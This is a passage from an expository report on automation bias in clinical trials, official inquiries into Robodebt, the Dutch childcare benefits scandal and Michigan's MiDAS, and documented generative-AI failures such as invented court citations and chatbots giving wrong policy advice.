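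With the staff's consent, researchers would plant errors in low-stakes tasks and count how often people accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones. They would need both counts because wording that made people reject everything would reduce over-reliance without improving anyone's judgement. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors accepted from 80 to 77 per cent, they would need about 2,900 independent answers in each group, and considerably more in practice because answers from the same person or office resemble each other. A study of this size may be feasible, since Velez and colleagues have already run a large chatbot experiment over several weeks.

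If the offices with human-like wording accepted more errors after a year but not in the first week, the critics would be right that the effect builds up. If only the offices with the explanation improved, employers should focus on describing how the assistant fails rather than changing the verbs. If no group did better than another, the critics could still blame a century of science fiction, but an experiment couldn't test that explanation because researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up without science fiction.

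## Experiments on people's reliance on wrong machine advice

People accept many wrong answers from machines, no matter how the machines are described to them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with the videos, participants submitted Theta's answer about three-quarters of the time, although half its answers were wrong. Aviation researchers noticed the same tendency in cockpits long before ChatGPT, and the term "automation bias" comes from their work.

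Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a false output, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A crew makes the first kind if it shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, and the second if it overlooks falling oil pressure because no light came on. A doctor can make either kind with a chatbot, by treating a disease it wrongly suggested or by failing to look for one it never mentioned.

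### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the early experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained the results mainly in terms of attention. People doing several tasks at once monitor the automated one less because the manual ones compete for their attention. The effects appeared in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. Simple practice didn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

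Some of this inattention is reasonable. If checking an answer takes two minutes and the machine is wrong one time in five, a checker finds a mistake every ten minutes on average. If the machine is wrong one time in a hundred, finding each mistake takes 200 minutes on average, and a busy person will be tempted to stop checking. Whether that is a good decision depends on how serious the mistake could be, which can range from a misspelt name to a missed tumour.

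*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once, and when their shift is nearly over. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal. That makes sense, because a false alarm at least leads someone to look at the patient.

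### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary references and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

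The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

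The result shows that 20 hours of training was not enough, though the course may still have helped, since there were no untrained physicians to compare with. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians who received bad advice did worse than they would have done alone.

The trial may also have measured only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A textbook with misprints would lower doctors' scores too, but that would not be automation bias. To show that it made a difference that the advice came from a machine, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same errors from a human colleague. The distinction matters more to psychologists than to patients, because wrong advice can harm patients whatever its source.

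Research on advice gives some idea of whether machines get special treatment. It often measures how far people move towards what an adviser tells them:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first estimates 20, hears 40 and settles on 30, the advice has a weight of 0.5, because the doctor moved halfway towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that people typically move about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice, and about 45 per cent when it comes from an algorithm. In the paper's own experiment, pathology experts moved about halfway towards an AI's estimates on a closely related measure. These numbers come from different people doing different tasks, so they are only weak evidence that people give more weight to machine advice. Moving halfway is roughly what a sensible person would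 do with well-meant, independent advice. But the pathologists also moved towards the AI when it was wrong, though not as far.

Wrong advice can do much more damage when it comes from a machine that has just been right several times in a row. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The product did not exist, so these figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

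Critics predict that human checkers miss many errors, and the best way to test this is to compare how people perform with and without machine advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

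### When the advice helped

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to work like a colleague. It analysed each case, listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's opinion before forming their own. The other group first wrote down their answers using only conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases, and could revise them after seeing the AI's opinion.

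Clinicians' first answers, given before they saw the AI's opinion, served as the baseline and scored 75 per cent. Clinicians who revised those answers after a second opinion from the AI reached 82 per cent, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent. The AI working alone averaged 87 per cent, and the researchers hadn't planted any errors. Part of the gain in the second-opinion group may have come from looking at the case again, since the trial didn't ask anyone to revise without the AI. A second look can't explain the result for the group that saw the AI's opinion first.

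The same team had found much less benefit a year earlier. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested doctors on the same cases with ordinary access to GPT-4, which did not significantly improve their scores. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent, and the doctors may have gained little from it because they didn't know how to prompt it. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since then to the design of their system. But 32 per cent of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later one, so experience may have helped too.

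The doctors in the earlier trial would have scored higher if they had deferred more to the model, which is a problem for an account of harm based only on deference. The critics could reply that a model's score on six tidy vignettes is weak evidence of its value in a clinic, where someone must examine the patient and decide which tests to order. Everett and colleagues make the same point about their own vignettes.

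There is less evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in which the researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted its assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans showed no significant differences. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the physicians would have caught a serious error, because the comparison covered all the advice without singling out the cases in which PreA was wrong.

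### How often advice can be wrong before it stops helping

Combining the trials in Pakistan and the United States gives a rough break-even point. The calculation is only an illustration, because the trials used different doctors, cases and versions of the model.

Start with the American clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first and scored about 10 points more than the baseline. Take that as the value of right advice. In Pakistan, flawed advice cost 14 points averaged over six cases, but only half of the cases contained errors. If those cases account for the whole loss, wrong advice scores 14 ÷ 0.5 = 28 points below right advice, which puts it 18 points below no advice at all. If a share p of the advice is wrong, the average change in a doctor's score is

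10 × (1 − p) − 18 × p = 10 − 28p

Advice raises the average score as long as it is wrong in fewer than 10/28 of cases, or about 36 per cent. The average rises by 7.2 points if the advice is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and falls by 4 points if it is wrong in half.

The true break-even point could well be higher. The 10-point gain came from a model that made some mistakes, so advice that was always right would presumably have added more. The errors in Pakistan were also chosen to be clinically significant, and a typical chatbot error may do less damage. But the formula also gives gains and losses equal weight, which pushes the estimate up, because a wrong diagnosis can kill someone, while a slightly better list of next steps usually doesn't save anyone. If each point lost below the unaided score counts three times as much, the break-even point drops to about 16 per cent (10 ÷ 64).

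### What an average can hide

Suppose a hospital's AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. By the same arithmetic, the hospital's average score will rise by 7.2 points, and it will probably be pleased with its purchase. But out of every 1,000 patients, 100 will have a doctor who does 18 points worse than he would have done alone, and the average doesn't show which patients they are.

This happened on a small scale in Everett and colleagues' trial. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's care, scores rose in 52 cases after the AI's second opinion and fell in 12, or 8 per cent. All but one of the falls were by one point out of four. Everett and colleagues say that a decision to deploy such a tool should consider how often it makes clinicians perform worse and how badly that could hurt patients.

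Rosbach and colleagues found a less favourable balance among the pathologists. Their 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system. About half of the system's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

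On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. A sample with too few can produce a false negative, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. A small error that crosses this threshold can therefore matter more than a large one that does not. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, the experts moved their estimates across the threshold to agree with it. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 38.

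So the experts' estimates improved on average, but after seeing the AI's advice they changed more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some of those 38 reversals might have happened anyway, because people's estimates of tumour cells vary and nobody repeated the task without the AI. But the 7 per cent rate that Rosbach and colleagues report (38 out of 560) probably understates the problem, because the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right and those in which the expert had no correct answer to abandon. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found rates between 6 and 11 per cent in other medical specialties.

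There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if checking is the first thing people give up when they run out of time. The experts also gave the AI more weight when they were rushed.

### Rarer errors and unseen ones

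A better system makes fewer errors, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. The number that get through is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people miss. If medical software is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and reviewers miss half the errors, 100 get through. If a new version is wrong in 20 cases and the reviewers, who now trust it, miss nine-tenths of the errors, 18 get through, so patients are much safer even though the reviewers have become much worse at catching errors. When reviewers already miss half the errors, a new version that makes fewer than half as many will let fewer through even if the reviewers miss all of them.

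People get worse at coping with the errors that remain. Slides hosted by NASA summarise decades of research as the rule that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. By the time it fails, the operator has lost track of the situation, as the crew of Flight 447 had. An 18th error that nobody is ready for, in a cockpit or an intensive care unit, could be worse than any of the previous hundred.

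The medical trials don't test well how people rely on a system that is seldom wrong, because their error rates were far higher than a good product's. Qazi and colleagues' physicians faced errors in half their cases, and Dratsch's radiologists faced them in almost a third of cases after the first ten. People who meet that many mistakes have more chances to become suspicious, so the trials may overstate how much doctors check a reliable system that their hospital has used for years.

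In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how often the machine was wrong, but they measured people's willingness to use it, not whether they caught its errors. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one error, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

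A person who expected the same success rate to continue and didn't mind risk would have valued these chances at 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids moved in the right direction, but by only 6 cents instead of 20. They were also too low, especially for the best version of the tool, which people used less than they should have. This looks more like algorithm aversion, in which people drop a program after seeing it make small mistakes, than automation bias. However, the participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do that.

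Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected the easy errors to put people off more. When a tool fails at a simple task but succeeds at a complicated one, its abilities don't follow the human pattern, so its next answer should be harder to predict. The similar bids suggest that ordinary users may not take this brittleness as a warning even when they can see it.

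They also saw every error and were told the success rate before they bid. A doctor who accepts a machine's wrong diagnosis may never find out it was wrong, in which case the error won't reduce their trust in it. This may explain why the same people avoid a tool they have seen fail but rely too much on one whose failures are hidden.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

An obvious remedy is to have the machine explain its advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 American radiologists who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a medical journal. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a best guess with little or no explanation, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.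 The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group. Those who saw its best guess or a list of five diagnoses improved by 5.0 and 2.5 points respectively, but neither gain was statistically significant. The list seems to have misled radiologists when GPT-4 was wrong. Those who saw it gave GPT-4's top diagnosis between 63 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong, compared with about 30 per cent for those who saw the step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors don't consider others.

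They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors, but their figures support this less well than they support the case against lists. Radiologists who saw only a best guess followed wrong advice between 25 and 31 per cent of the time, so the reasoning made them no better at rejecting it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases) than when it gave a best guess (75 per cent) or a list (65 per cent for the top item). When the researchers compared only cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, although another analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice still found one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

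Experience is a more dependable protection, but hospitals can't supply it on demand. In Dratsch's study, the drop in accuracy caused by wrong suggestions was over a third smaller for the most experienced radiologists than for the inexperienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years in the field relied less on the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation in breast imaging, also found much less automation bias at the higher of two levels of training. If hospitals use AI to do the work that junior doctors would have learned from, they may end up with fewer people who can check it. A law that requires human oversight will accomplish little if the person checking the AI is a tired trainee under time pressure.

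The pathologists were more confident when they had the AI's help, and their confidence in an assisted answer rose with how much they had relied on the AI to reach it. If a supervisor asks reviewers whether they are sure, some of those who checked the AI's advice least will therefore express the most confidence.

Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's should also keep them from being drawn towards it. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, the clinicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI first, and scored 8.9 per cent lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. One reason may be that their answers influenced the AI. The clinicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and although it was instructed to disregard them, its supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48 per cent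 of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A clinician who was wrong could therefore find the same mistake repeated in the AI's second opinion. To avoid this, a hospital could have the model finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, and show the doctor that analysis only after he has written down his own, though neither group in the trial worked this way.

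## Official findings on automated government decisions

The doctors and pathologists in these trials could reject a machine's advice, and no patient depended on their answers. People on welfare are in a weaker position, because they may learn of an automated decision only when a demand for money arrives. Some of the best evidence of what happens to them comes from official inquiries, which can require documents and question ministers under oath. Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan have all investigated failures in automated decisions at length.

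### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010. The Department of Human Services devised it, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it relied heavily on "income averaging". Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals, so the department spread each total evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

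Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, the student appears to owe

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$3,900

The true debt is zero. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the student earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the commission, wrote in The Conversation that steady earnings were unlikely for the many people without standard full-time hours, particularly students.

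The department used averaging to establish debts, although it might have been reasonable to use it just for choosing cases to look into. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called averaging "patently unreliable" when used "without other evidence". Recipients had to disprove the debts, which could mean finding payslips from five years earlier.

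Counts of the people affected vary. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, while Mortgage Business reported that it raised A$1.73 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people. The second count is probably higher because not everyone paid. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement issued when the commission reported, refers to more than 500,000 victims. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food or died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

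Several people and institutions could have stopped the scheme. The cabinet could have rejected it in 2015, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the cabinet submission was being prepared. The commission also found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous individual appeals, yet the scheme continued until 2019. The anti-corruption commission cleared four people, including Scott Morrison, who started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds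 two others corrupt*, the commission blamed his failure to notice the misleading advice on shortcomings in the departments.

The Federal Court ruled Robodebt unlawful in 2019, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. By then, SBS News reported, the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the total debts it had raised. Withnell and Wilson are unlikely to face trial over these findings. The anti-corruption commission did not refer them to prosecutors because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal court.

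### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case involved machine learning, although most of the harm came from what officials did to the parents they suspected. About 583,000 Dutch households receive an allowance for childcare. From 2013 the tax administration's benefits department used a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains how the model worked in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model compared each application with the examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but couldn't see why they had scored high. A high score could delay payment and lead to a request for documents.

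One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority confirmed its use from March 2016 to October 2018 and ruled it unlawful and discriminatory. The department had removed it only because it no longer improved the predictions.

The department's penalties could ruin a family. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), describes an "all or nothing" rule under which a missing signature could cost parents a whole year's allowance that they had already spent on childcare. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally owed the most. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 monthly instalments. If parents couldn't pay, officials could seize their cars and force the sale of their homes.

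A separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare businesses, and the department stopped the allowances of whole groups of their customers. Senior officials assumed, without data, that 80 per cent of these parents were in the wrong and 20 per cent were innocent. In one case the department treated parents as suspects even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the business.

The law did not require the all-or-nothing rule. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the department that it could reduce an allowance in proportion to the error, and called the strict approach merely "arguable". The department chose the strict approach, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted it. The responsible minister, Frans Weekers, wanted parents to pay only the contribution they had missed, but he gave in after officials told him the strict approach was his only legal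 option. His successor, Eric Wiebes, supported a milder rule in late 2014 but dropped it when officials at another ministry opposed it.

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on the harsh treatment of 232 families. Within a month, Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence of parents suffering unnecessarily, an answer he later described to the inquiry as idiotic. Until 2019, the next minister thought the case was isolated.

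According to the inquiry, around 10,000 families were wrongly accused of fraud and forced to repay tens of thousands of euros (Reuters, 2021). The government promised each family at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021 (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The data protection authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). But in 2024 many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, and one couple was still trying to get their children back from foster care (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024). A second parliamentary inquiry held all three branches of government responsible and warned that "it could happen again tomorrow" (Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024).

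### MiDAS

Of the three systems, Michigan's came closest to making decisions itself. The state's unemployment agency launched the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state said it would operate "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

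That figure is the share of accusations that were false, which can be high even when a system is right about most claimants, as with the invented fraud detector. But MiDAS also had a serious fault. State records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* suggest that it failed to import data properly, so it often accused people without the information it needed. The state's auditor general also found that MiDAS approved and paid benefits, then reversed its approvals and charged the recipients with fraud.

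The agency could accuse people of fraud without anyone reviewing their cases. When people appealed, the fraud finding was upheld only 8 per cent of the time. But the agency's notices were so inadequate that people missed the deadline to appeal, as Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports. The state also had a financial reason not to examine the accusations closely. A news report in the AI Incident Database says a state fund made up mostly of fines from fraud claims grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the budget.

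Steve Gray exposed the false accusations as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency. He thought the state had wanted fewer people to get benefits. The share of Michigan's unemployed who qualified had fallen from 40 to 27 per cent, and he told Bridge Michigan that this "was baked into the system". The software can't have caused all of that fall, since the state had tightened its eligibility rules two years before MiDAS began.

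The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start checking the system's findings, and it later reopened old cases. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 of them. The agency reversed about 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year. Associated Press (2017) reported a much higher error rate, 93 per cent, for determinations made by the computer, so neither figure should be applied to every fraud case of the period.

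### Software or policy

The three cases had different causes.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical error** | None needed, since the sums followed the formula | The risk model used nationality | Faulty data import and reversed approvals |
| **Unlawful policy** | Debts based on averaging alone | Stopping payments to whole groups of parents | Fully automated findings, which a congressman said broke federal law |
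| **Removal of staff** | Letters could go out before staff checked the debt | Staff remained but couldn't see why the model chose a case | No routine human check until late 2015 |
| **Burden of proof** | Recipients had to disprove old debts | Parents had to document every detail | The accused had to appeal, often without proper notice |

Robodebt is strong evidence that a system doesn't have to be intelligent to do great harm, because a clerk with a calculator could have done the averaging. For the same reason, people can object that the critics are blaming technology for bad policy. One test of this objection is whether perfect software would have prevented the harm. In Australia it would have changed nothing. In the Netherlands, the department had adopted its all-or-nothing rule before it had the risk model. A perfect model would have found more parents who had made small mistakes, and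 the department would have reclaimed a year's allowance from each of them. Better software would have prevented much of the harm only in Michigan.

The remedies proposed in Australia also suggest that policy was mainly at fault. Of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), only two deal directly with automated decisions. Most of the others concern matters such as legal advice, budget proposals, debt collection and the treatment of people on benefits.

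Critics reasonably reply that automation affects which policies a government can carry out. Robodebt was practical because the department could raise a debt from data it already had, without paying someone to investigate. The commission also recommended that managers listen to frontline staff, who can see when a debt makes no sense. Dutch ministers were thinking about mass processing long before they had a learning algorithm. In 2004 the Council of State's advisers recommended a hardship clause to allow exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the benefits department had so many payments to make that it should operate like a machine.

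"Automation" is therefore a better word than "AI" for most of what went wrong, as Bender would say. But the inquiries give less support to the idea that people deferred to computers. Dutch judges deferred to tax officials, who cited the judges' rulings as a reason to carry on. Australian officials persisted despite the tribunal's decisions. Money seems to have mattered more. Robodebt was supposed to save money, Michigan collected fines, and the Dutch department received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the sum every year by cutting incorrect awards. The second Dutch inquiry concluded that such arrangements gave officials "an incentive to look for more fraud, even where none existed". More capable software could have worked out each Australian's real fortnightly income from payslips, but only if the department had been willing to collect them.

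### Human error and automated error

Inquiries are good at establishing who knew what and when. They can't show how often automated decisions go wrong in general, because governments set up inquiries after scandals, which leaves out the systems that worked. They also don't usually show whether caseworkers would have done better. Michigan's 93 per cent error rate, for example, would be easier to interpret alongside the error rate of the people who judged fraud before 2013.

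The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights came close to such a comparison when it studied who the Dutch tax authorities had selected for investigation. It describes the results on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. For each selection method, the institute divided the odds of selection for people of foreign descent by the odds for people of Dutch descent. An odds ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment. In 2014 the ratio was 8.39 for the risk model and 16.10 for the anti-fraud team. If each had selected 1 per cent of parents of Dutch descent, the model would have selected about 7.8 per cent of parents of foreign descent, and the team about 14 per cent.

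So the team's investigations were even more lopsided than the algorithm's choices. This is a reason not to assume that human judgement is fairer, but the ratios don't show which made more errors, because they don't include how many of those selected had done nothing wrong. The team also targeted particular childcare businesses, so its figure partly depends on who their customers were, and it used its own computer searches. A fair test would give the same claims to caseworkers and to the software, then have reviewers count the false accusations and missed frauds without knowing which had made each decision.

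### Albania's virtual minister

None of these three systems used a language model, and official findings on governments that use one may take years. Robodebt began eight years before its royal commission reported, and the Dutch risk model was seven years old when the first inquiry finished. More than a year after announcing that a chatbot minister, Diella, would decide public tenders, Albania's government doesn't seem to have handed over much of the work.

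In November 2026 Diella still had the title of virtual minister and presented a procurement reform by video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. But in a speech published on a government page, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Prime Minister Edi Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. He said that Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and that AI would help analyse risks and draft documents. According to the page's introduction, people will still make the decisions.

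The accusations surrounding Diella concern human corruption. Sula's (2026) *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* calls the chatbot a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle money. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the agency that created Diella was under investigation for rigging tenders, according to 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*.

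## Recorded failures of generative AI in use

Generative AI produces text, images or code on request. Evidence of its failures in use usually comes from a court ruling, an audit or a company's letter explaining what went wrong. Like the official inquiries into government systems, these documents can establish what happened in one case but not how often such failures happen.

### Invented cases in court

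Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz searched for precedents with ChatGPT, then about three months old. On 1 March 2023 Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and submitted the resulting court filing without looking up any of the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, called the legal analysis in one of the invented cases "gibberish". That case starts with a man's wrongful death and then turns to a different man who couldn't board his flight.

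Schwartz had failed to find that decision when he searched for it, but cited it to the court anyway. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Castel found bad faith mainly because of what the lawyers did next. Avianca's lawyers wrote on 15 March that they couldn't find the cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca stood by them until late May and filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000. The model made the first error, but the main cause was a careless user, since anyone who took the failed search seriously would not have cited the decision.

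Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected decisions like this one since April 2025. His list grew from 149 cases that June to 690 in December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But new cases are becoming less frequent, which Charlotin largely credits to better models. He logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the first half or so of the fourth. Charlotin, who has built a tool to catch hallucinations, told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

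The failures have continued, even among people who should know better. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, where two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes an extract in which the newspaper said it understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Nobody has named the model. A search engine can put such an answer above the links whether or not the user wanted one, so this prosecutor may have been less reckless than Schwartz, but she still had to check that the case existed.

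Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments that found at least 25 affected cases in those countries in 2026. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. A police officer in an assault case gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could produce. The Court of Appeal condemned this but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, and the officer lost frontline duties. Because Copilot apparently did what the officer wanted, the case is good evidence that people misuse AI but no evidence that AI is brittle.

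### Two chatbots with wrong advice

Air Canada's chatbot is a famous example of AI failure, although it may not have used a language model. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the bot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The bot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. On a page linked in the reply, the airline ruled out claims after travel, and it refused Moffatt's claim.

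In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself, which he called "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

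The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that it isn't clear whether the bot used AI. The conversation took place almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so someone may have typed the wrong policy into a script. The ruling is poor evidence about language models, but it is still useful to the critics because it holds a company to what its automated system tells a customer.

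New York City released a chatbot in autumn 2023, on Microsoft's cloud platform, to help business owners check the rules they had to follow. When journalists tested it in 2024, it said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. It also got the minimum wage wrong. The city then added a warning not to use the responses as legal advice, although giving such advice was largely the chatbot's purpose. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, as saying "That can't happen to government" when he brought up the Air Canada case on a panel.

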